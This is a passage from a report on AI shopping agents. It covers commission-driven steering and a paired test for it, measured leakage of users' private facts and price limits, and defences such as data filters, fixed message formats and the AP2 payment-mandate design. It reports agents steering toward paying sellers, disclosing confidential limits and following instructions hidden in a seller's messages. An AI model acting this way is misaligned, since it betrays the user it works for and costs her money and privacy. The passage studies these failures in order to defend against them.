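By contrast, telling the agents in ACES to ignore position barely helped. This may be because the preference for sponsored products came from an instruction, which a second instruction can override, while the position bias came from training. If so, a user can counter steering that comes from an instruction by adding a sentence to her agent's standing instructions, provided she knows to do it. This would protect her less against a provider that trained its preferences into the model or removed cheaper products before the list reached the model.

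A sudden change in what an agent buys is weak evidence of steering, as the Gemini update shows. A preference for one brand is also weak evidence. Allouah and colleagues found that, with no commission involved, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. To identify steering, a tester has to change the commission and keep everything else the same.

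### A paired test on the refrigerator

Suppose two refrigerators both fit the gap and can arrive by Friday, and the only difference that matters to the woman is price. Model A costs $650 and Model B costs $790. A tester runs the purchase twice in separate sessions, giving the agent the same request, the same stored information about her and the same listings in the same order. In the first run, neither seller pays the provider. In the second, B's seller pays a commission of 8%, or $63.20, and the provider's system handles that fact as it would in normal business. The tester runs 100 of these pairs, changing the order of the listings from one pair to the next.

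The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | With commission: chose A | With commission: chose B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without commission: chose A** | 83 | 11 |
| **Without commission: chose B** | 1 | 5 |

Without a commission the agent bought the dearer model 6 times, which is ordinary error or bias. With one, it did so 16 times. The difference of 10 purchases in 100 is the steering effect. Only the 12 pairs in which the choice changed carry information about it, and 11 of those changed in B's favour. If the commission had no effect, a split at least that uneven would turn up about 6 times in 1,000. (How many pairs a test needs in practice is a matter for auditors.)

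Steering is tempting because the ten extra sales of B earn the provider $632, and a user who overpays has nothing to compare the purchase with. Those sales cost users $1,400 in total, but the amounts are small per purchase, at about $63 for the provider and $140 for the user. Errors made without any commission cost users another $840, so a tester who looked only for steering would miss more than a third of the harm.

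The tester should then move the commission to Model A. A loyal agent's choices should stay roughly as they were without one. If the agent now buys A more often, the commission is still influencing it, even though users save money this time. *Selective Elicitation* likewise includes cases in which the sponsored item is the best one, so that a test doesn't count every sponsored sale as disloyal. The tester should also save the agent's questions and shortlist, because the agent may have steered the user at those stages.

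Liu's TourMart is the closest published equivalent. One language model played an online travel agency and wrote messages to sell a trip, while another played the traveller. The same traveller considered the same trip twice, once after a message from a model that had been told about commissions and once after a plain factual description. A fixed formula decided whether the traveller accepted, and the message could change the trip's apparent value by at most 5% of the budget, which would be $45 of the woman's $900. With one model as the traveller, the sales message produced 7.7 more acceptances per 100 pairs than the factual description, based on 143 pairs. With another model, it produced 3.5 more per 100, and 3.0 more in a larger run of 270 pairs.

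These numbers are a poor guide to the effect on any real travel site, because Liu deliberately chose trips that the traveller was close to accepting or rejecting, where a small push has the most effect. The factual description also had neither a commission nor sales language, so some of the effect may come from the persuasive writing alone. The refrigerator test avoids this problem by using the same agent, with no restrictions on what it writes, on both sides of each pair.

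Access is the harder problem, because only the provider can switch off the commission and test whether its agent's choices change. An outsider may not even know which sellers pay. Its best option is probably to record the agent's choices before and after a seller starts paying, and compare them with the agent's choices of similar products whose sellers never paid. The result will be less certain, because prices and stock will also have changed. If the provider trained the preference into its model, switching off the commission in the agent's instructions won't reveal it. An insider would have to compare the model with a version trained without that preference.

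### Proposed cures

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, want users to have agents without a conflict of interest. They distinguish a representative, who acts for one side as a lawyer does, from a go-between such as a matchmaker. Platforms are go-betweens that take a cut, and Kapoor and colleagues expect the agents that platforms build to do the same, with far more intimate knowledge of each user. They propose an agent advocate that acts only for its user and runs on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user can inspect what it does. They ask governments to ensure broad access to computing power and to models that no platform owns, to support open standards, and to make rules against shutting out competitors.

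An agent advocate would have no reason to prefer a refrigerator whose seller pays. It could still prefer the one in the top row, because independence from platforms doesn't remove bias in the underlying model. Shops would also have to give it access, and they may refuse, as Amazon did when it banned Muse.

A more modest proposal is disclosure of payments. In a report presented in Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard argues that agents should either work for their users or make clear that they work for a company. She also recommends transparency, audits and the duties of loyalty that bind human agents. Liu points out that labels are hard to keep when an assistant summarizes. A reader can discount the hotel marked as sponsored on a page of ten, but when an assistant condenses the page into a sentence of advice, there is no place for the label. Providers also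 have a commercial reason to keep disclosures vague, since honest ones can reduce users' trust. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing an advertisement for a product that users had asked for made them trust the AI less.

Disclosure would probably do more good if testers could use it. If providers had to publish which sellers pay them, how much and since when, outsiders could run a reasonable version of the paired test without the providers' help, and users wouldn't need to read the disclosures themselves.

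A ban on commissions would go further. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) is mainly concerned with companies that profit from keeping users engaged, but its argument also supports a ban. It argues that correcting a system's behaviour can improve its answers but leaves the developer with the same conflict of interest when it makes its next decision. Montoya makes much the same complaint about the Google remedies. But a ban alone would leave the provider free to favour its own shop or profit from the user's data, and sellers could rename a commission as a marketing fee, so someone would still have to test the agent.

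The most direct attempt to build such tests is Loyal Agents, a joint initiative of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation. It has published research on negotiation between agents and on how users can delegate authority to them, and is developing ways to measure whether an agent understands and follows its user's preferences. It has not yet published loyalty scores for commercial agents. Consumer Reports seems well placed to produce them because it has experience testing products against their makers' wishes.

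### Who pays for the agent

The main objection is that agents cost money to run, and commissions and advertising can cover that cost for people who won't or can't pay. At an assumed 5% commission, two $200 purchases a month, each a little below Muse's average, would bring in $20, the price of the cheaper subscription that includes Dots. A ban would force a provider to find that money elsewhere, and many users might prefer an agent slightly biased by commissions or advertising to a monthly bill. Even a biased agent could be an improvement for someone who would otherwise have bought the first refrigerator she saw.

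The objection is strongest when the user can see what she is giving up. In the invented test, steering cost the average user $14 per purchase, but she would have no way to learn this and compare it with the price of a subscription. A subscription does not guarantee loyalty either. The clients in K2's investigation paid their agencies for advice, and the agencies took rebates anyway. Nothing prevents a provider from charging $20 a month and also taking a commission.

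*Monetizing Intelligence* models a single provider that offers plans with different quality, prices and amounts of advertising. The provider's main difficulty is funding the service with advertising while still giving users a reason to pay for a better plan. This gives the provider some interest in making the cheap plan worse than necessary. If steering is part of what makes it worse, the people who can't afford to overpay for a refrigerator will get the least loyal agents. *Just Ask for a Table* raises a similar worry about assistants recommending harmful products to users in financial distress. These users can't shop around, so asking for a neutral comparison, which worked well elsewhere, offers them little protection. Cheaper computing should make loyal agents more affordable, but a provider can spend the savings on a more capable model without reducing the advertising.

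## Limiting what the agent tells the other side

A loyal agent can still hurt its user by revealing too much. A dealer needs to know only that the woman needs delivery by Friday, but her agent might also explain that her insulin has to stay cold and say that she can pay up to $900.

### Sorting what she knows from what the dealer needs

Privacy researchers often judge such messages by contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. On this view, hardly any fact is private in itself. The woman's pharmacy needs to know about the insulin, but an appliance dealer does not. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) describes a flow by the people involved (the sender, the receiver and the person the information is about), the activity it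 belongs to, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as a promise not to forward it. A change in any of these can make an appropriate disclosure inappropriate.

Agents make the norms harder to identify, because one instruction can set off actions in several settings at once. If the woman's agent also files an insurance claim for spoiled insulin that afternoon, the insurer needs the information the dealer shouldn't get. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether to revise the theory, add to it or replace it. Some think the basic idea is sound and only its application has to change. Buying an appliance is a fairly easy case, because people have long done it and mostly agree on what a shop should know.

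Contextual integrity is less helpful with the $900 limit, which isn't especially intimate but would be expensive to reveal. Agency law, the body of law on people who act for others, covers this better. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) uses it to derive a test for negotiating agents, and counts three kinds of fact as confidential: sensitive personal facts, weaknesses such as a deadline, and the limit itself. Some of the woman's facts fit more than one of these categories.

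| Fact | Does the dealer need it? | Does it weaken her bargaining position? | Is it private? | What the agent could write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is 70 cm wide | Yes | No | No | The exact width |
| Postcode | Yes, to quote for delivery | Perhaps, if prices vary by area | Slightly | The postcode without the street |
| Name and full address | Only after the sale | No | Yes | Nothing until she buys |
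| Delivery by Friday | Yes | Yes | No | A question about available delivery days |
| The old refrigerator has failed | No | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Limit of $900 | No | Yes | Slightly | An offer, without the limit |
| Insulin | No | Yes, because it explains the hurry | Yes | Nothing |

### Why a list of forbidden facts fails

The simplest safeguard would be a list of things the agent must never mention. This works for the insulin but not for the deadline, because the agent needs to mention the deadline to arrange delivery in time. But if the list allows that, the agent can also tell the dealer that the user is desperate.

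*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes the same problem for companies' purchasing agents. A message that hints at low stock or a deadline can shift bargaining power, but the company can't solve this by hiding such information from the agent, which needs it to plan. The paper proposes checking each outgoing message, taking into account who will receive it and whether the talks are still exploratory.

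Often the agent can get what it needs by asking a different question. It could ask the dealer for all the available delivery days, settle the price, and then choose Friday. The dealer still finds out the date, but too late to raise the price because of it. This won't work if the agent's first search filtered the shop's catalogue by delivery date, as happened in the purchase described earlier.

The right level of detail also varies. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) sorts a user's data into facts unrelated to the task, facts that are related but private, and useful facts that should be shared in less detail. In one example, a couple is looking for a house, and the wife's parents visit every month from Vancouver. An estate agent needs to know that the couple wants room for family guests, but not who visits, how often or from where. A list of forbidden data types handles this poorly,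 because both the general and the detailed version are about family.

### How much agents leak

Several research groups have measured leakage, the disclosure of information that the task did not need or that was inappropriate to share in that setting. Each group defines its leakage rate differently, so a 5% rate in one test can reflect worse behaviour than a 50% rate in another.

In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents talk to each other. They used ten invented people with an average of 147 personal facts each, and 49 tasks such as writing to a landlord or an employer. Pairing each person with the nine others on every task gave 4,410 dialogues. The leakage rate is the share of inappropriate facts that the first agent stated in full at any point in the dialogue. The models were all open, mostly small, and from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. Over six turns,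 they leaked roughly 1% to 5% of these facts on average. If 100 of the woman's facts are off limits, a 5% rate still means that the other side learns five of them.

Longer conversations made some models leak more. Without a privacy instruction, the leak rate of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, rose from about 1.6% in one-turn conversations to 4.9% in six-turn ones. (An appendix table gives both figures ten times as high.) This threefold rise is the largest that Sharma and colleagues report. A larger Qwen model's rate stayed about the same, and a Llama model's rose by about 40% from a very low level. Within a conversation, the models leaked most in the first turn or two, which in a purchase is probably before the dealer has named a price.

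Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents, including several leading commercial models, on a benchmark called AgentCIBench. In each of its 117 scenarios, the agent saw the contents of a user's calendar, messages and other apps, and had to produce one message, calendar entry or note. An output counted as a leak if it contained at least one forbidden item. Twelve of the 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked least often, in 13.7% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro most often, in 98.3%.

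These scenarios are deliberately hard. Goel and Gurevych found them with an automated search that favoured cases in which other models completed the task but also leaked information, and they treat the results as a ranking of agents, not as a forecast of everyday leaks. The scenarios also included no opposing agent. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check her to-do list and send a colleague "the remaining" for a status update. It sent all 12 items, including those about the vet and the plumber. A human assistant would have left out the personal items, though the user had more or less asked for the whole list.

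In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested eight of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 265 workplace scenarios. A run failed if the system used an inappropriate fact, exposed any fact to the wrong colleague, or missed a fact that the task needed. Between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed, depending on the model and the arrangement of agents, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that no configuration they studied was acceptable. The measure is strict, because a run that missed one fact counts the same as a run that revealed a diagnosis. The arrangement in which everyone shares one agent fails every time by definition. The users were also cooperative colleagues on a shared system, unlike a buyer and a dealer.

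Gupta and colleagues' breakdown by type of fact is more useful for the refrigerator purchase. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked as a single agent, it passed on only 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task. But it passed on 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact the task did need, and 42.9% of the facts that only looked relevant. The agent is therefore probably less likely to mention the insulin if it appears in an old pharmacy receipt than if it appears in a calendar entry reading "fridge by Friday, for the insulin."

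A dealer's agent may also ask questions. In ConVerse, the other side's agent requests private facts and gives a plausible reason for needing them. On travel bookings, the share of these attempts that succeeded ranged from 27.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 88.5% for GPT-5. In two other domains, Claude Sonnet 4 revealed even unrelated facts in 58% to 72% of attempts. These models date from 2025, so progress since then may explain part of the gap between these rates and the 0.2% above, but agents clearly leak more when the other side asks.

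Liu's test is the closest to haggling. Seventeen open-weight models negotiated refunds, bills, deposits and sales against a scripted opponent, usually a firm's agent. Across 1,435 negotiations, individual models stated the user's limit 2% to 80% of the time. All but one revealed the limit more often than they accepted a deal worse than it. They evidently treated the limit as an instruction but didn't keep it confidential. Liu did not test the leading commercial models, which may do better.

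Small risks of a leak also add up over several errands. Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyFlow*, gave agents sequences of about six errands involving email, calendars and notes. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which leaked least of the six models tested, did so in 10.5% of errands. If leaks were independent, it would have about a 51% chance (0.895⁶) of completing six errands without one. In the test, 52.9% of its sequences had no leaks.

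| Test | What the leakage rate counts | Who is on the other side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Share of all inappropriate facts that the agent stated in full | A cooperative agent | About 1–5% over six turns |
| Goel and Gurevych | Share of scenarios with at least one forbidden item in the output | A recipient who doesn't reply | 13.7–98.3% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Share of runs with a leak or a missing fact | Colleagues on a shared system | 79.6–100% |
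| Gomaa and colleagues | Share of attempts to extract a fact that succeeded | A service's agent that asks for private facts | 27.6–88.5% (travel) |
| Liu | Share of negotiations in which the agent stated the user's limit | A scripted opponent, usually a firm's agent | 2–80% |
| Staab and colleagues | Share of errands with at least one leak | Mostly recipients of email | 10.5–31.9% |

### Whether useful agents have to leak

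Sharma and colleagues conclude that more capable agents leak more information, and that this is a structural feature of current systems. If they are right, users have to choose between an agent that protects their information and one that does the job well. Gomaa and colleagues found a similar pattern. GPT-5 covered nearly all of what users had asked for but leaked the most, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked much less but left more of the work undone.

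Goel and Gurevych, by contrast, found only a weak relationship between usefulness and leakage across their 15 agents (a correlation of 0.49, which could be chance). Claude Opus 4.7 included everything the task required in 81.2% of scenarios and still leaked the least. When Goel and Gurevych added privacy instructions to three of the agents, leakage, counted only where the agent attempted the task, fell by 33 to 36 percentage points from an average of 51.7%, and usefulness rose by 16 to 23 points.

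The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Sharma and colleagues define capability as the share of necessary facts that an agent passed on, so a talkative model will tend to score high on both capability and leakage. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen models shared more and leaked more than the 30-billion-parameter one, so size wasn't the cause. Adding a privacy instruction in their experiment cut average leakage by about 61% and barely changed how many necessary facts the agents passed on. Talkative models leak more without such an instruction, but a given model can still become more selective.

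Some of the gain in usefulness, however, probably came from GPT-5.4, which had refused 41.9% of the scenarios before it received clearer instructions and so had a lot of room to improve. Under one of the new instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro still leaked in 29.1% of the tasks it attempted, down from 92.4%. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, which used newer models, every measure that reduced leaks also made the system less useful.

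### Instructions

The easiest defence is to add a few sentences to the agent's instructions, which a user can do herself. Goel and Gurevych tried three versions. The first was an instruction to read only the fields that the task required. The second was a short checklist, including whether each item was necessary and suited the recipient. The third required the agent to name the recipient, and what was appropriate for that recipient, before writing anything. All three reduced leaks about equally, and the third raised usefulness the most.

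A vaguer instruction may not help. When Staab and colleagues told three models to preserve the user's privacy, the share of errands without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash got slightly worse, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less useful without leaking less. The instructions that worked made the agent go through specific questions, which may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed. Staab's agents had to search mail and calendars over several errands, while Goel and Gurevych's agents mostly wrote a single message. Specific wording doesn't always help either. Liu gave one model a checklist of its duties and found no significant improvement.

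The wrong instruction can increase leakage. When Sharma and colleagues told their agents that finishing the task was of the utmost importance, leakage rose by 39%, even though the same instruction warned against sharing private information. Telling an agent to get a refrigerator by Friday whatever it takes may have a similar effect. Even with a good instruction, the model still has access to every fact, so it can disclose one by mistake or in response to a persuasive question.

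### Filters on the user's data

Data minimisation means giving a system only the data its task requires. AirGapAgent, by Bagdasarian and colleagues, uses two models to do this. Before any contact with the other side, the first model sees the user's task and her data, and selects what the task needs. The second model talks to the other side and receives only the selected data. The dealer can't persuade the first model to release information about her insulin, because the dealer never communicates with it, and the second model doesn't have that information.

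In Bagdasarian and colleagues' test, an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent protected 94% of private data, but only 45% when asked a single manipulative question. With the filter, it protected 97%. The test dates from 2024 and used tidy profiles and one question per conversation. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) adapted the filter for longer travel conversations from ConVerse and found that 67.3% of attempts to extract private facts from GPT-5 still succeeded. The filter either passes a fact whole or blocks it, so the agent receives in full any fact that the task needs in some form, and the other side can get that fact by asking.

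Abdelnabi and colleagues' own filter makes the user's data less specific. An exact age becomes "adult," and a home address becomes a region. The rules depend on the task, so the agent may learn about the user's allergies when it plans a trip but not when it looks for a house. Used alone, this filter cut successful attempts against GPT-5 on travel bookings from 88.5% to 29.3%, without making the plans worse. The filter needs example conversations to learn the rules from, and an extra language model call each turn.

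Coarser data doesn't solve the woman's hardest problems. "This week" reveals her hurry almost as clearly as "Friday." Several coarse facts together may also identify her, as Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge. The agent also needs some access to the $900 limit to judge an offer. A developer could keep the limit in a separate program that returns only whether a given offer is acceptable, so that the model writing the messages has no figure to reveal.

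Filters can also remove facts the agent needs. Gupta and colleagues tested two filters that cut the share of inappropriate facts used by GPT-5.6 Sol from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of necessary facts it gathered fell from 97.0% to between 74.6% and 77.9%. If a filter removes the width of the gap, for example, the woman could get a refrigerator that doesn't fit.

*Agent-Native Applications* suggests checking the finished message, which can be even worse if the checker doesn't know the message's purpose. Goel and Gurevych had a separate model delete private items from drafts without telling it the task. Leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but usefulness also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%. A checker that knows the task and the recipient should do better, although Goel and Gurevych did not test one.

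### Fixed message formats

The other side's messages can cause leaks. A firm's agent may invent a reason for needing a fact, create false urgency, or include text that the user's agent mistakes for an instruction. In Liu's test, agents that received instructions hidden in the opponent's messages followed them in 5% to 57% of cases. Training a model to recognise all these tricks is difficult because the other side can keep rephrasing them.

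Abdelnabi and colleagues restrict what can reach the agent instead. They define a format for each kind of task, with fields such as price, dates and star rating. A language model translates each incoming message into these fields. Ordinary software then deletes anything the format doesn't allow and replaces names with codes such as "hotel_3," in case a name contains a hidden instruction. A request for the user's prescriptions never reaches the agent, because the format has no field for it.

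On travel bookings, this measure alone cut the success rate of attempts to extract private facts from GPT-5 from 88.5% to 20.7%. Adding the filter that makes data coarser cut it to 7.8%. With both in place, the success rate of attempts to make the agent act against the user's wishes fell from 55.3% to 3.3%. GPT-5's plans improved slightly, perhaps because the agent had less irrelevant text to process, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed slightly less of its work.

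Someone has to write or learn a format for every kind of purchase, and the method suits travel and insurance better than open-ended work. It also discards useful remarks that nobody foresaw, such as a dealer's warning that the door needs five centimetres of clearance. A lie still gets through if it fits the field, and so does an expensive extra that the user doesn't need. Such extras accounted for most of the remaining failures in which the other side influenced the agent's choices.

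Developers could also use fixed formats for outgoing messages, which would leave the agent no place to mention insulin. But a fixed format protects people only if its designers leave out revealing fields, and the advertising industry's bid requests include them.

### Tracking where data may flow

A stricter approach labels each piece of data with who may receive it. The label stays with the data as the agent works, and software blocks any message that would break the rule. Information about the insulin might be labelled for the pharmacy and the insurer, so that nothing derived from it could go to a dealer. Staab and colleagues summarise two systems of this general kind, CaMeL and FIDES.

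This gives firmer protection than a model's judgement, but only if the labels are right, and the woman is unlikely to label ten years of email. It also works poorly in conversation. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that such systems assume the agent can determine its actions in advance from trusted sources such as the user's request, while in a negotiation the next step depends on what the other side has just written. Also, once a language model has read about the insulin, anything it writes might reflect that knowledge, so the software would have to block all of its later messages to the dealer or risk missing a paraphrase.

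Staab and colleagues' PrivacyFlow replaces the fixed labels with reasoning. Before the agent acts, a planning model lists each piece of information it intends to send, where the information came from and what the recipient already knows. It then works out what the recipient could infer, and approves the plan, revises it, blocks it or asks the user. This might catch a message that leaves out the word "insulin" but mentions medicine that has to stay cold.

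Across six models, PrivacyFlow reduced the number of errands with a leak by between 53% and 80%. But with PrivacyFlow, Gemini 3.8 Flash took about 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as much text, and DeepSeek V3.2's usefulness score fell from 0.90 to 0.72. No software enforces the approved plan, so the agent can depart from it. In about half of the 200 remaining failures that Staab and colleagues examined, the planner had approved more detail than necessary, such as a street address when a postcode would have been enough.

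### Proofs without the details

Sometimes the other side needs to confirm a fact but doesn't need the underlying data. With selective disclosure, a trusted body such as a bank or a public authority signs a set of facts about the user, and she reveals only the one the other side needs. Cryptography can reveal even less, by proving that a statement is true without showing the data behind it. The woman's agent could prove that she lives within a dealer's delivery area without giving her address, or that she can pay the price under discussion without revealing her limit.

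Such a proof requires an issuer willing to sign the facts and a dealer willing to accept it, and they may not bother for an ordinary refrigerator. Proofs are more useful for age limits, discounts and credit. The agent can still reveal more in the message it sends with the proof, and some facts, such as entitlement to a disability discount, are sensitive even without details.

In bargaining, the agent's behaviour can reveal a number that the cryptography hides. Suppose the woman's agent opens at $600 and always closes half of the remaining distance to its limit. Its next offers are $750 and $825. The dealer sees rises of $150 and then $75. If the dealer assumes that the rises will keep halving, it can calculate that the offers approach $600 + $150 / (1 − ½) = $900, which is the agent's limit.

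Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, proposes adding controlled randomness to the offers. The method aims for differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the visible behaviour would be almost as likely if the secret were slightly different. For two similar limits *x* and *x*′ and any set *S* of possible offer sequences, it requires

Pr(offers in *S*, given *x*) ≤ e^ε · Pr(offers in *S*, given *x*′) + δ.

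The smaller ε and δ are, the less the dealer can learn. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, the method reduced the accuracy of an opponent's guesses by 43% to 50%, while the success rate and the value of the deals stayed above 90%. The opponent could still learn something, and real dealers may have other clues, such as how quickly the agent replies.

### Asking the user

Some disclosures are up to the woman. She might be happy to mention the insulin if it got her a place on Thursday's van. An agent can't learn this from general norms, but it can ask her without the dealer seeing the question.

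Staab and colleagues let PrivacyFlow consult a simulated user, which it did in 3.1% of errands with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 25.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% with GPT-5.4. If disclosures the user approved don't count as violations, the share of sequences completed reasonably well and without a violation rises from 69.9% to 98.2% for GPT-5.4, but only from 75.1% to 76.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

GPT-5.4's result is less impressive than it looks because the simulated user approved most of what the agent proposed. A real person asked a question on nearly every errand will probably start approving without reading. It would make more sense to ask her once at the start about the few facts that matter, and again only if the dealer requests something new. That still depends on the agent recognising which facts matter, and many of the leaks above happened because it didn't.

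Limits on what an agent tells the other side are still needed even when the final deal requires approval. Liu added a check in code that stopped one model from taking binding steps without permission. Unauthorised agreements nearly disappeared, but the model revealed confidential facts as before because the check didn't read its messages.

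## Verifying the other side and capping what the agent may agree to

An agent can keep all of the woman's secrets and still send her money to a shop that doesn't exist, or agree to a total above her limit. Her agent has to check who it is dealing with, and someone other than the agent has to check what she authorised. Advertisers ran into fake sellers years ago, and their solution only partly worked.

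### Counterfeit sellers in advertising

A bid request names the website whose ad space is for sale, and bidders once had no good way to check the name. A fraudster could put a well-known newspaper's address in requests from a worthless site and charge the newspaper's prices, which the industry calls domain spoofing. *Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023), a study of advertising fraud revenue, notes that some fraudsters also sold the same space several times without showing any ads.

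The IAB's technical arm responded with two kinds of public list. Under the 2017 ads.txt standard, a publisher posts a file at a fixed address on its website. The file lists each company that may sell the publisher's ad space and the account that company uses. Under sellers.json, each exchange or supply-side platform posts a list of the sellers it pays, with the same account numbers.

Suppose a bid request offers ad space on the site where the woman reads about insulin, through account 1234 at an ad exchange. A careful bidder looks for that exchange and account in the site's ads.txt file, then looks up 1234 in the exchange's sellers.json file to see who receives the money. If the site doesn't list the account, the offer is probably counterfeit.

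This catches crude spoofing, but only if publishers keep the lists accurate and bidders read them. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) cites earlier studies that found fairly low adoption and serious misrepresentation, and concludes that the lists cannot prevent fraud on their own because nobody enforces them. Some sites hid content or posed as other sites. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022) examines pooling, in which unrelated websites sell under one account. The entries in both files can then match even though the bidder can't tell which site its money supports. Compliance may have improved since these studies.

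The files that firms post under the Personal Agent Protocol have a similar weakness, because each contains whatever the website's owner puts in it.

### What a signature proves

When a dealer's agent offers the woman a refrigerator, her agent must check who runs it, whom it acts for and what it may commit to. A digital signature establishes only the first of these. The sender signs a message with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. If the public key is on the dealer's website, the signature links the agent to that website.

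A valid signature doesn't show that the dealer is honest. A swindler can register a convincing web address, publish a key and sign every message correctly. A real dealer can also sign a false statement about how quiet a refrigerator is. The buyer's agent needs other evidence of honesty, such as how long the dealer has traded and whether earlier customers received their goods.

Each side also needs to know whom the other's agent acts for, which may not be the company that runs it. A marketplace may run one agent for hundreds of dealers, and the woman needs to know which of them will owe her a refund. The dealer has the same problem with her agent, because a signature from Meta or OpenAI would show that the agent runs on that company's service, but not that a customer asked it to buy anything.

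The dealer's agent might also promise free delivery without the dealer's authority, so her agent should rely on the promise only once it appears in terms the dealer has signed. The equivalent on her side is a mandate, a checkable record of what she has authorised. Agents in experiments sometimes overspend, so telling her agent the limit isn't enough. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on. Standards for mandates are somewhat further along.

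### A purchase with a $900 limit

The most detailed public design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is now developing further. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably stop an agent from following malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads. The design therefore treats every agent, including the user's own, as a possible attacker. Ordinary software with fixed rules does all the checking, and the screen where the user gives approval may not rely on a language model.

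AP2 uses two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the woman buys and goes to the dealer. The payment mandate covers what she pays and goes to the credential provider, the company that holds her card details, such as a digital wallet. A mandate is open while it contains only conditions and closed once it refers to one purchase. If she is present at the checkout, she signs the closed mandates herself. But she may be at work all day and want the agent to finish the purchase without her.

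1. Her agent finds two suitable models and three dealers. It drafts an open checkout mandate that lists them, and an open payment mandate with a maximum of $900. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent that stole them couldn't use them.
2. The approval screen shows her the drafts. She confirms with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs both mandates and returns them to the agent.
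3. The agent fills a cart at one dealer, whose system returns a signed checkout: $870 for the refrigerator and $40 for delivery.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this purchase and signs them with its own key. Both include a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the terms.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, whose software checks the signatures and the dealer's name and then compares the amounts. In cents, 87,000 + 4,000 = 91,000, which is more than 90,000. It refuses, returns a signed receipt with an error code, and issues no payment token (the single-purpose code that a dealer needs to collect the money).

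The agent can't argue with this refusal, because no language model takes part in it. Once the agent has the rejection, it may use the open mandates again. Suppose the dealer also offers a slower van for $25. The new total is $895, and the credential provider issues a token for that checkout only.

6. The agent sends the dealer the token and both checkout mandates. The dealer's software confirms that the hash matches its latest checkout and that the model and the dealer are on the woman's list.
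7. The dealer passes the token to its payment processor, which confirms that the payment mandate belongs to the same checkout and takes the money. The processor and the dealer each return a signed receipt.

The dealer never checks the $900 limit. AP2's standard conditions for a checkout mandate cover only the items and the merchants, and the price condition is in the payment mandate. This helps keep her walk-away price from the seller, but doesn't guarantee it. The token can carry the payment mandates through the dealer to the processor, and AP2 allows a merchant to be its own processor. A dealer that acts as its own processor could learn her limit after the sale and remember it for the next one.

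Small errors in the software could also undo the protection. The documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50. A developer who followed that example and entered 900 might cap the woman's agent at $9, which would be annoying but safe. If the software instead read 90,000 cents as dollars, her agent could agree to spend up to $90,000.

### What the limit leaves open

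A mandate can enforce only the conditions it contains. AP2 has no standard condition for a refrigerator's width, delivery date or right of return. Developers can add conditions, but a checker must reject any it doesn't recognise, so a new condition is useful only once the other companies support it. If a model on the list is two centimetres too wide because the agent misread its width, it still passes every check.

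The mandate also permits any bad deal below the limit. The dealer would have accepted $600, but AP2 will let her agent pay $895. The designers accept this and aim only to cap the worst loss. That cap covers only the payment made through AP2, so a dealer could get around it by charging $870 through AP2 and collecting $40 in cash at the door.

A malicious or confused agent might also try to buy from two dealers with the same mandate, at a cost of up to $1,800. AP2 forbids this, and credential providers and card networks may reject the second purchase, but they don't have to. A mandate can include a total budget, but that condition is intended for repeated purchases. For a single refrigerator, much depends on the software that guards the agent's key, which should refuse to sign again until the first purchase has been rejected. An early expiry date also helps. The sample mandates last one hour,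 though an agent waiting for a sale would need longer.

The largest gap may be in who signs for the user. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* permits two versions. In one, the user signs with a digital credential from a bank or another issuer. In the other, dealers and payment companies keep a list of agent providers they trust, and the provider signs after obtaining the user's consent. The second version is simpler, but the mandate then proves only that the provider vouches that she approved. If the provider earns a commission on the sale, an independent credential is clearly better.

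### What the other schemes check

AP2 handles only authorisation, and other protocols handle the rest of the purchase. The Agent2Agent protocol carries messages between agents, and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers carts and checkouts. OpenAI and Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol as another way to buy inside a chat, while Visa and Mastercard have schemes for recognising agents that pay by card. The entries below for Agent2Agent, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and the card networks describe their 2025 versions, and later versions may include more checks.

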